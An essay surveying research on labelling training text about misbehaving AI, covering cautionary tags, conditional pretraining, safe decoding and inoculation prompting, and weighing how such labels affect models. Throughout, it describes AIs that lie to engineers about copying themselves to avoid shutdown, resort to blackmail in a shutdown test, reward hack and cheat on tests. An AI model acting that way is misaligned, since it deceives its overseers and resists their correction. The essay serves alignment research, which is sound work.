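SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, uses its tag to detect unsafe content. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmful content and inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" only into the segments that scored as unsafe. They inserted it at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the segment's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict this token like any other.

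If the model learns this pattern well, then roughly

P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is unsafe | text so far).

The tag's probability thus gives an estimate of danger at every word. Maini and colleagues use it in Safe Beam Search. The system keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by a token. It then checks how likely the tag is to come next, discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest. With a cautionary tag, the system might drop a candidate in which the AI denies having copied itself and keep one in which the AI admits doing so, provided the model recognises the denial as a lie.

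Scattering the tag suits detection better than conditioning. At a 5% rate, the first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average, so the model learns the opening of each unsafe passage without a warning. In a passage as short as the one about the backup server, the lie could come before the first tag. A developer who wants both effects could put one tag at the start and scatter others through the text, though SafeLM did not test that arrangement.

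SafeLM's results combine the tag with several other changes. The team also rewrote harmful web pages to explain their dangers, and added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests and articles that teach moral lessons. After safety training, all the models, including an ordinary one, almost always refused harmful requests. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety, and measured how often they complied:

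| Pretraining | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the tag and guided decoding | about 8% |

The tag and the decoding method together seem to account for the last 12 points. Training on only the safest text made the results worse, which is another reason to keep harmful text in the training data in some form.

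Maini and colleagues also compared their method with a model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the tag only during safety training. After the mathematics training, that model complied about 30% of the time, versus about 8% for the model tagged from pretraining onward. This agrees with the 2023 finding that early labels work better, but the models differed in more than when tagging began. The model tagged late was apparently pretrained without the rewritten text and moral lessons. The model tagged early was also given tagged examples again in post-training so that it would keep interpreting the tag correctly, so its 8% figure doesn't show that a tag learned only in pretraining would last.

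Some of the same researchers later compared starting these changes at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, and after 60% (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). Safe Beam Search generally worked best on models trained with tags from the start, and those models' internal activations also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly. The exception was an attack using specially optimised strings of text, which models with a later start resisted better.

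With ordinary decoding, the safest models were generally those trained only on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of training. This result is more relevant to cautionary tags than the first, because the tags are meant to work with ordinary decoding. However, the tag was only one of the changes whose timing varied. Models that received these changes earlier also trained on more altered data, but Sam and colleagues note that more of it did not consistently make a model safer.

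### Labels for the source of a text

Gao and colleagues applied conditional training using the web domain each document came from, such as Wikipedia's, as the label. This label involves no judgment about whether the text is good or bad. They put it before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

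The unlabelled final phase was meant to help the model work without labels. A model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when the labels were absent, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Adding the final phase raised the average to 56.7. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training worked nearly as well, with an average of 56.4.

The labels still had an effect after the final phase. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than in ordinary generation, and starting one with 4chan's address slightly lowered scores on general-knowledge questions. So a learned association can persist through 16 billion tokens of unlabelled pretraining. Gao and colleagues did not study whether it persists through post-training.

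A developer using a cautionary tag should change this final phase, either keeping the tags on the stories about lying machines or leaving those stories out. If the stories appeared without their tags, the model would learn that untagged AIs lie too, and the rate in the example would move from 11.5% back toward 70%. Removing web addresses doesn't cause this problem, because a missing address is supposed to mean that the text could come from anywhere, while a missing cautionary tag is supposed to mean that the text is not one of these stories. There is also less need for a separate phase with a one-sided tag, because most of the corpus is already unlabelled.

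The speed-up probably wouldn't carry over to a cautionary tag either. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses made pretraining faster, but quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores do help. A cautionary tag is either present or absent, so it is about as coarse as a label can be.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. By the same logic, naming a new control token "cautionary" has no effect by itself, because the model learns the token's meaning from the text around it. A short label in ordinary English might behave differently, because the model would already have learned what the words mean.

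### When labels make a model worse

Training with labels can weaken a model's ability to work out the label for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages whose rules they controlled. Five two-way choices defined 32 possible grammars, and a label revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sequences carried the label. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence and counted how often they completed it grammatically.

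| Choices revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a sum over labels like the one above. Without a label, the model has to infer one from the prompt and then continue accordingly. Labelled training makes it easier to learn how to continue from a given label but gives the model less practice at inferring the label. Short prompts don't contain enough clues to make up for this, though long ones do. Average prediction loss on unlabelled text was nearly identical for all the models, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem.

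The row for one choice is the closest match to a single cautionary tag, and it shows negligible harm. This is reassuring, although a small model completing artificial sequences is very different from one trained on novels. The risk would be greater with separate tags for lying, sabotage, blackmail and so on, because a model trained that way might be slower to identify the kind of story when a short prompt has no tag.

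*Steerable by Design* takes conditional training much further in that direction. Castillo and colleagues' main model, with 3 billion parameters, has 844 labels, each for a feature of the upcoming text, identified from another model's internal activations. A separate part of the network processes the labels, where the text cannot alter them. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts its own for the next stretch of text. If trained on the thousand passages, it would presumably predict deception at about the usual rate unless a developer switched that feature off.

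The large vocabulary is meant to address a problem with every hand-picked label, including a cautionary tag. The developer has to choose the label before pretraining, and if it turns out to include or exclude the wrong text, correcting it means pretraining the model again.

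## What a cautionary tag marks and who decides

Before pretraining, a developer who uses a label must decide what it means and which words it covers. Korbak and colleagues' method works with any scorer, so it doesn't specify either.

Their own tokens were preference tags, which sort text by whether people would want the model to write it. A cautionary tag instead marks text in which an AI misbehaves, and it presents that conduct as a warning. The two kinds of tag often sort text differently. A forum insult fails the preference test but involves no AI. A researcher's careful account of a model that lied to its testers passes, since developers would want an assistant to be able to write it, but it describes the conduct a cautionary tag is meant to mark.

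The difference affects how people can use the finished model. With a preference tag, the developer can set the good token and leave it on, since hardly anyone wants the toxic text. But plenty of people will want the text a cautionary tag marks, such as a novelist who asks for a thriller about a lying ship's computer. Without the tag, a model that had learned it perfectly would write a ship's computer that confesses. The developer wants to control how the assistant behaves, and a tag that controls what the model depicts helps only to the extent that the two are correlated.

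### Earlier proposals

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss labels that record where a text came from in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of whatever its developers' data collection would pick up. They worry mainly that such a model, asked for brilliant research, might predict what a powerful and hostile AI would write. They suggest marking training text with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for a post from a particular research forum in a particular year. The labels would also help the model separate fact from fiction. For example, the address would help settle whether a text headed "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" is a serious book or an April Fools' joke.

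Their preferred format puts the web address and date, in random order, between special marks at random points in the text. A researcher can then insert the opening mark anywhere and see where the model predicts the text came from. Unlike a cautionary tag, a web address is a record that anyone can check.

Turner's March 2025 post, published under the name TurnTrout, applied conditional training to writing about AI. It offered the method as one candidate remedy to compare with others, including filtering and gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Turner asked for three pieces of work, each to go ahead only if the one before gave positive results:

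1. Build a dataset that can detect self-fulfilling misalignment, and use it to measure existing models.
2. Compare the remedies on small models.
3. Have an AI company try the remedies at large scale.

Turner later added a notice that people who are pessimistic about AI should keep sharing their opinions, because the intervention should happen in training. AI Futures Project likewise asks how anyone could get the whole world to stop discussing alignment. Tagging fits this approach because writers can publish what they like and the developer adds the tag afterwards. A commenter on Turner's post proposed something close to a plain-English cautionary tag, in which an AI would repeatedly insert text into the dangerous documents to make them safer, but conceded that the idea sounded far-fetched.

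### Fiction, wrong, not you

A tag on the backup-server story could have any of three meanings: "this is fiction", "this is wrong" or "this is not you". All three are true of that story, which makes it easy to treat them as one. Other texts separate them:

- In an invented story, the model itself, under its own name, admits to a tester that it deleted a file. The story is fiction, but the conduct is right and the character is the model.
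- A genuine log shows the model lying to a tester. The conduct is wrong, but the log is real and the liar is the model.
- A news report describes another company's assistant owning up to a mistake. The assistant is not the model, but the report is true and the conduct is right.

"This is fiction" and "this is not you" would offer little protection against stories like those in *Story Imprinting*, which were plainly fictional and had only human characters. "This is wrong" applies most broadly, because it doesn't depend on whether the events happened or who the character is. But many villains know they are doing wrong, so a model could learn the judgement and still predict a character who ignores it.

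No version of the tag covers all the relevant text. *Story Imprinting* describes a study in which Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which training documents had most influenced particular model outputs. In one output, an assistant said it did not want anyone to shut it down, and one of the most influential documents was a story about a person struggling to survive in a desert. The story contains no AI and no misconduct, so nobody would think of tagging it.

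### Document, sentence or speaker

The backup-server story might continue like this:

> "No," the system said. "I don't have access to that server." The copy was nearly complete. The engineer turned to the scheduling assistant, which ran on the same machines. "It does have access," the assistant said. "The copy started at nine."

If the developer tags the whole document, one mark goes before the first word. The model learns that a text with this mark contains a deceptive AI somewhere. The same mark covers the honest scheduling assistant and the liar, so the model also learns that AIs that expose other AIs appear mainly in tagged text. In a long novel, the mark may be a hundred thousand words away from the lie.

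If the developer tags individual sentences, the tag goes just before the system's denial. The model learns that the tag precedes a lie and that the assistant's correction is ordinary text. But an annotator that reads one sentence at a time will miss the lie, so it has to read the whole scene.

Tagging only the lie leaves the narration unmarked, and narration can transmit a trait by itself. *Story Imprinting* tested this with stories about people who help others with spreadsheets. The helpers always gave good advice and never mentioned their own feelings, but the narrator described body language that suggested they liked the work in one set of stories and disliked it in the other. When asked to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional-support tasks, a model chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on the "liked" set, 16% after the "disliked" set, and 43% after neutral stories.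 By analogy, if the narrator describes the system's quiet relief when the engineer believes its lie, that description might need a tag as much as the lie does.

If the developer tags by speaker, the mark goes before everything the first system says, true or false. The model learns that this character is the bad example and the scheduling assistant is not. The annotator has to keep track of who is talking, which is easy in a transcript but harder in a novel. Since a convincing liar is usually helpful, this method also marks a good deal of ordinary, useful help as cautionary.

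Each of the three meanings applies to a different unit. Whether something is fiction is usually a fact about the whole document, whether it is wrong is a fact about a particular act, and whether the model is speaking is a fact about the speaker. A single tag with all three meanings will therefore be misplaced for at least one of them.

Castillo and colleagues label each segment of 128 tokens separately, so labels can change within a document. In conversations, they also start a new segment whenever the speaker changes. Each label can mark a feature as present, absent or unspecified. For a cautionary tag, the unspecified option would distinguish passages that haven't been checked from those that have been checked and cleared.

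### Hard cases

Four kinds of text show where a simple rule such as "tag any text about a deceptive AI" breaks down.

| Text | Fiction? | AI's conduct wrong? | Someone other than the model? | Best place for a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety paper about a real model that deceived its testers | No | Yes | Depends on the model | The quoted model outputs |
| Novel that sides with its deceptive AI | Yes | Disputed | Yes | The deceptive acts, if anywhere |
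| Transcript of an earlier version of the same model lying | No | Yes | Partly | The model's lines |
| Honest AI explaining how AIs deceive people | Either | No | Either | Nowhere |

In the safety paper, only the model under study behaves badly. Tagging the whole paper would also mark the authors' methods, caveats and advice as part of the warning. An assistant that later helps a safety researcher needs to write the way those authors do, normally with no tag in the prompt. Tagging only the quoted outputs avoids this problem but may miss a paraphrase such as "the model then told the tester that the file was missing".

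The sympathetic novel is hard because the tag contradicts the story's own moral. Suppose the AI lies to a violent regime to protect the people it is hiding. Many readers would call the lie right, but a developer might still not want an assistant that decides for itself when to deceive people. Minder and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas that raise the same problem. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep the drug. In the test, hiding them counts as deception, and therefore as the risky choice, even though it also counts as an act of care. A developer who tags such a story is taking a side. Leaving it untagged also has a drawback, because an assistant tends to pick up more from likeable characters.

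A careless tag would do the most harm when applied to an honest explanation of deception. An AI that tells a student how a model might hide its goals uses all the words that a keyword search for deceptive AI looks for. Tagging this explanation would teach the model to associate candid talk about deception with misconduct, even though the developer wants the untagged assistant to be candid.

### When "this is not you" is partly false

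The third row of the table raises an honesty problem. Anthropic publicly reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a shutdown test, and a later Claude model may well read that report in pretraining. A tag meaning "this is not you" would be true in a narrow sense, since the new model has different parameters, but misleading because the two models share a name, a developer and probably much of their training text.

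The claim is also a forecast, because the developer attaches the tag before pretraining, when nobody knows how the finished model will behave. If training goes badly and the model deceives people, even the tags on novels become partly false, because the machines in them then resemble the model.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this when discussing metadata. They point out that a label is only one more observation, which someone could have faked or got wrong. If the model assigns some probability to mislabelling, it will stay uncertain about what the label means. They therefore suggest that developers commit in advance to using only genuine metadata in training, and make that commitment as obvious to the model as they can. They think false metadata in a prompt is acceptable after training, provided the model has learned to predict its training data specifically, rather than any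 similar text.

By the same reasoning, a few false tags could weaken all the others. A capable model could compare the tagged reports with what it later learns about its own name and maker. If it found that "this is not you" was applied to reports about closely related models, it might conclude that the tag shows what the developer would like it to believe. It would then have less reason to trust the tag on a novel. Nobody appears to have tested whether models discount labels in this way. False tags could also lead an assistant to answer wrongly when a user asks whether models like it have ever deceived anyone, since some have.

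One solution is to word the label so that it stays true, such as "an earlier model did this, and its developers treated it as a failure". Another is to describe a situation in which the model itself may misbehave. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a new token to name such a situation, a quarantine mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode but behave well otherwise. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the assistant recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the reply plays down a possible heart attack and that, outside the mode, the assistant would have sent the user to emergency services.

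The team next trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token in its instructions, then tested it without the token. On questions like those in the training data, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had not been trained on the documents. The wording of the instructions was therefore not enough, and the model had to learn the token's meaning from the documents. Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, reduced harmful advice further.

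This is the closest published experiment to a cautionary tag, and some of its documents show AIs deceiving people. But its message amounts to "this is you, in a mode where we allow it", which is nearly the reverse of "this is not you". The developer makes the statement true by training the model to misbehave in that mode. A developer who only wants the model to read about the backup server has no reason to grant such permission.

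### Stating a norm instead of a fact

A label that states a norm, such as "An AI in this position should tell the engineer about the copy", avoids the problem of truth because it makes no claim about who the AI is or whether the event took place. It applies equally to a novel, a safety paper and a log of the model's own misconduct, and a report that some model broke the norm does not refute it.

One example is the moral commentary used by Minder and colleagues, a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, on the preceding part of the document. In their account, the model learns what the world is like from the document and what the assistant values from the reflection. A reflection on the backup-server story could include both the fact that AIs sometimes lie to avoid shutdown and an objection to such lying. Reflections can also handle the sympathetic novel, because they have room to cover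 the character's reasons and a single token does not.

A norm stated in a reflection after the lie cannot affect how the model predicts the lie, only how it predicts the reflection. The model might learn that AIs lie in such situations and that commentators disapprove, as is the case in much science fiction. Whether such a label affects a model's behavior is an empirical question. Someone also has to choose the norm, and the sympathetic novel shows that people will disagree about it.

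### Who does the labelling

In practice, a few people write instructions and a model applies them to millions of documents. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution (a list of principles for the assistant) and a guide to writing reflections. A classifier graded each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the team annotated everything graded 3 or above. They also annotated an equal amount of harmless text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material. Human reviewers helped refine the process, and another model then wrote the reflections. The annotations covered 51.4 million documents in total.

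Whether a news article about AI counts as cautionary can depend heavily on which model analyses it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 such articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations. They asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the moral of each article and for keywords that summed it up. An article counted as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list that included "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "accountability". The percentages below follow from the coefficients of their statistical model and apply to one of the eight wordings of the question.

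| Region of the news organisation | Cautionary according to Gemini | Cautionary according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 65% | 48% |
| Middle East | 54% | 37% |
| India | 49% | 32% |
| China | 46% | 29% |

A large share of AI news therefore already has a cautionary moral. That does not seem enough to protect a model, since the unfiltered web text in *Alignment Pretraining* presumably included plenty of such reporting and still did more harm than the filtered text. One possible reason is that the warnings are written for people. An article about the need for regulation covers what a government should do about AI, but not what an AI should do when an engineer asks it a question. A cautionary tag would have to supply a moral for the AI, so a developer could not simply reuse the one in the article.

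The two columns also differ greatly, though both models read the same articles. The odds that GPT-4o found a cautionary moral were about half the odds for Gemini. Neither model was obviously misreading the articles. Human raters who checked a sample judged GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of articles and Gemini's for 82%. A developer who switched annotating models could therefore change the tags on many documents without either version being clearly mistaken. Models might agree more often on deception, which is a narrower idea than caution, but they would still disagree about the sympathetic novel.

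North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was. The models rated 33% of the North American AI articles as negative, compared with 41% of a comparison set on other subjects, so the negativity was not specific to AI. An annotator that responds to gloomy prose would therefore tag articles in *The Washington Post* more often than those in *China Daily*, for reasons largely unrelated to what any AI did. To avoid this, the annotator would need instructions to base the tag on who deceived whom and ignore the article's tone.

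## Whether models learn from a label or only from the text

Even a correctly placed tag may not protect a model from the text it marks. If a prompt contains a false claim labeled as false, a model can use the label to disregard the claim. During training, each passage slightly changes the model's weights, and afterwards the model retains only the accumulated changes. A cautionary tag therefore has to alter how a story about a lying AI changes the weights, and it may not do so even if the model understands the tag in a prompt.

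### When training ties a story to its tag

A toy calculation shows what the tag has to achieve. Suppose the log-odds that a model continues a shutdown scene with a lie are *b* + *wt*, where *t* is 1 if the scene has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. Here *b* is a general tendency to expect lies from AIs, and *w* is the extra tendency that comes with the tag. If *p* is the current probability of a lie, one training step on a tagged lie changes both numbers by the same amount:

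Δ*b* = Δ*w* = η(1 − *p*),

where η is the step size. A step on an untagged honest scene lowers *b* by η*p* and leaves *w* alone.

Suppose *b* and *w* both start at 0, so a lie has a probability of 50%. The model then trains only on tagged lies until it gives them a probability of 95%. Both numbers are now about 1.47, and the probability of a lie without the tag has risen to 81%, although the model has never seen an untagged lie.

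Untagged honest scenes prevent this by pushing *b* back down, so *w* has to account for the tagged lies. In the earlier example of a thousand shutdown passages, training on the whole mixture ends with *b* at about −2.0 and *w* at about 5.1, which gives the 11.5% rate without the tag and the 95.7% rate with it.

A real network has billions of weights and doesn't divide each change equally, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the calculation suggests that training ties lying to the tag only if similar untagged scenes turn out differently. An assistant will also meet situations that no untagged story covers, and there the general tendency could determine what it does. The factor 1 − *p* also matters, because if the tag already makes the model expect a lie, training on one changes the model very little.

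### Tags for reliable and unreliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a tag can change how much a model learns from a statement. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of short document. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen.

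Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. The answers elsewhere in the data matched the person named in the definition if it had the reliable tag, but never if it had the unreliable one. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions, and then asked it about those aliases.

The model answered better when the new definition had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect, averaged over 20 runs, as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned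 from later text.

The tag seems to have had its effect while the model was learning the definitions, not when it answered the questions. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations as it answered, and the classifiers failed to predict which tag had marked the alias's definition. Gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights, may explain the effect. After the first stage, a new definition's gradient was closer to that of its matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as expected if this explanation is right, but they also made the model worse at everything, so the cause remains uncertain.

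This is the best evidence that a cautionary tag could work as intended, but the protection was incomplete. The model learned to ignore unreliable definitions when they appeared in the same prompt as the questions, but it absorbed some of the false ones when they were separate training documents. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition, even though the training questions contradicted the unreliable definitions.

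Other variations of the experiment bear on how to design a tag:

- **Accuracy.** When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the truth of the statement, absorbing false definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag. A few classifier errors would probably not ruin a cautionary tag, but a story about an honest AI could lose some of its good influence if the classifier tagged it by mistake.
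- **Position.** With the tag after the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on questions asking for the name and was weaker on the others. A cautionary tag should therefore come before the lie.
- **Ordinary words.** The researchers also skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. Even a plain-English denial may therefore give only partial protection.

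One result is an exception to the general pattern. When the researchers asked for names, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages.

The experiment also gave the model thousands of questions that showed which definitions to believe, which is much clearer evidence about its tags than a web corpus would provide. For a cautionary tag, the closest equivalent is untagged text in which AIs behave honestly, which shows that the tagged stories are a poor guide to AIs in general. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, so size is unlikely to be an obstacle, but the experiment used only toy datasets.

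### Source tokens and low-quality text

A label can also affect how well a model learns the unlabelled text around it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored per parameter. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which the model saw repeatedly. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once.

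When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, this junk reduced the useful knowledge it stored by up to a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography shrank the reduction to a factor of two. With 300 exposures, the model without the token still stored a third as much as a model trained without junk, while the model with the token matched the junk-free result.

A cautionary tag would mark the unwanted text instead. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the result also holds when a unique token marks every piece of junk, though they considered this impractical because junk comes from many websites. A developer with a classifier for deceptive AI could avoid that problem.

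The experiment doesn't show that a token stops a model from learning the text it marks. The model learned almost nothing from the junk even without the token, because it saw each of those people so rarely. Stories about deceptive AI are far more repetitive, with the same few plots recurring in thousands of versions. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the junk with many variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, this repetitive text didn't interfere with the useful facts. A model would presumably learn the plots about deceptive AI with or without a tag, though the tag could still affect when the model expects them.

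### Documents for and against reward hacking

Those experiments measured knowledge, but a cautionary tag has to affect behaviour. The closest test of whether disapproval in the text matters is a preliminary Anthropic study from January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which AI Futures Project cites. Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of synthetic documents, one in which Claude always reward hacks and one in which it never does and aims above all to fulfil the user's intent. They then continued training base models on one set or the other.

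The documents in both sets discussed cheating but never showed an AI doing it. Both sets used words related to reward hacking at similar rates, so any difference between the resulting models should come mainly from what the documents claimed about Claude. The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. They also checked the models' written reasoning for mentions of maximising reward.

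| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a series, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in a series, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training on documents about reward hacking thus increased or decreased the models' cheating depending on what the documents said about Claude. This is encouraging for a cautionary tag, because a model that learned only the topic would have changed its cheating in the same direction after both sets. However, one large model didn't cheat more after the "always" documents, and the smallest didn't cheat less after the "never" documents.

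The rows on reasoning are less reassuring. The "never" documents made the models cheat less but reason about reward slightly more. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of these documents describe following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. A text that condemns misconduct can apparently still spread the ideas behind it. In a further test, run after simple post-training that rewarded only correct formatting, the "always" documents increased deceptive behaviour and the "never" documents had no effect on it.

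More realistic post-training removed nearly all the extra deception, but some influence may have remained undetected. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, after which the models rarely reasoned about reward, and then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, and those that had earlier been trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

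This study did not test the main problem facing a cautionary tag, which is that a single token or a short comment, whether in the first or the third person, would have to counteract a vivid account of a lie. The "never" documents describe a well-behaved Claude and contain no scene in which Claude cheats and someone condemns it, so they resemble the aligned stories in *Alignment Pretraining* more than a tagged novel. They also repeat their claim across 92 million tokens, which the models were trained on three times.

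### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer takes training examples that show a bad behaviour and adds to each one an instruction to produce that behaviour. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams published the method in October 2025 and agreed on its name after discovering they were testing the same idea.

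In the simplest demonstration, from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

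The same team applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. General misbehaviour fell sharply for all three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow fault. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction of this kind cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The method worked equally well on all three, including two whose pretraining had included text chosen to improve their behaviour.

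In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the reward-hacking test, they fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed the visible test case by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on that test, the model learned to cheat less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

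MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Adding a line to the system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable prevented this other misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes this result and objects that a fix which depends on the wording of a prompt is not a fix. The researchers also saw signs that earlier papers on AI misalignment had influenced their models' behaviour. If so, the cautionary purpose of those papers did not fully neutralise their effect on the models.

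### Why inoculation works

Tan and colleagues think the instruction already makes the bad behaviour more likely in that context, so training does less to make it more common everywhere. This matches the factor 1 − *p* in the toy calculation.

Wichers and colleagues give a similar account as a formula. Let *T* be how strongly a model shows a trait, and *T*\* the level that the training data rewards. Then the change in the model's behaviour without the instruction is

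*T*(after, no instruction) − *T*(before, no instruction) = *k* · [*T*\* − *T*(before, with instruction)],

where *k* measures how far the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the instruction alone already brings out the trait at the level in the data, the bracket is zero and training changes nothing. The formula assumes that training fully reaches the target level. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1.

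The formula predicts that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four tests. The relationship did not hold in a base model that followed instructions too poorly for them to bring out any cheating. Wording also had effects that are hard to predict. One instruction meant to reduce flattery told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and it became much less effective when the researchers changed "Behave" to "Respond".

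MacDiarmid and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A model learns from pretraining that AIs which cheat tend to be bad in other ways, so learning to cheat makes it behave more like a bad AI. On their account, the instruction works because it presents the cheating as permitted, which breaks that association.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about a cautionary tag. If inoculation works by making the behaviour expected, a tag that condemns the lie can still help if it makes the lie predictable. If inoculation works by giving permission, such a tag would preserve the association between lying and being a bad AI. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction supports the first explanation because it makes bad behaviour expected without suggesting that it is acceptable. However, that evidence comes from fine-tuning on fixed examples, and permission could matter more in reinforcement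 learning.

A more sceptical explanation is that a model ties whatever it learns to any prompt used consistently in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found signs of this across seven set-ups. Desirable traits also became weaker when the prompt was absent. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next could restore the good traits but also brought back more of the bad ones. The sceptical explanation can't be the whole one, because instructions that describe the bad behaviour reduce emergent misalignment more than neutral ones do. The effect would still help a tag, which only has to tie deception to its own presence. The drawback is that behaviour tied to one context can return in a similar one, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*.

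### Giving a new token a meaning

An inoculation prompt uses words the model already understands, but a new control token has no meaning at first. Tan and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a label's meaning beforehand. They trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told it was Bob and in capitals when told it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of the two names in the instructions. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" was much less effective at keeping it from learning to use capitals, so a learned label can work, but not reliably.

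The quarantine-mode experiment described earlier used the same principle on a larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their model on subjects outside its fine-tuning. Without the token, it misbehaved in 17% of these tests, compared with 41% for the model that hadn't learned what the token meant. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

Some of this protection did not depend on the token's meaning. The team also trained models on documents in which the mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These models also misbehaved less than the untreated ones, though usually more than models whose documents described unsafe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents gave no protection.

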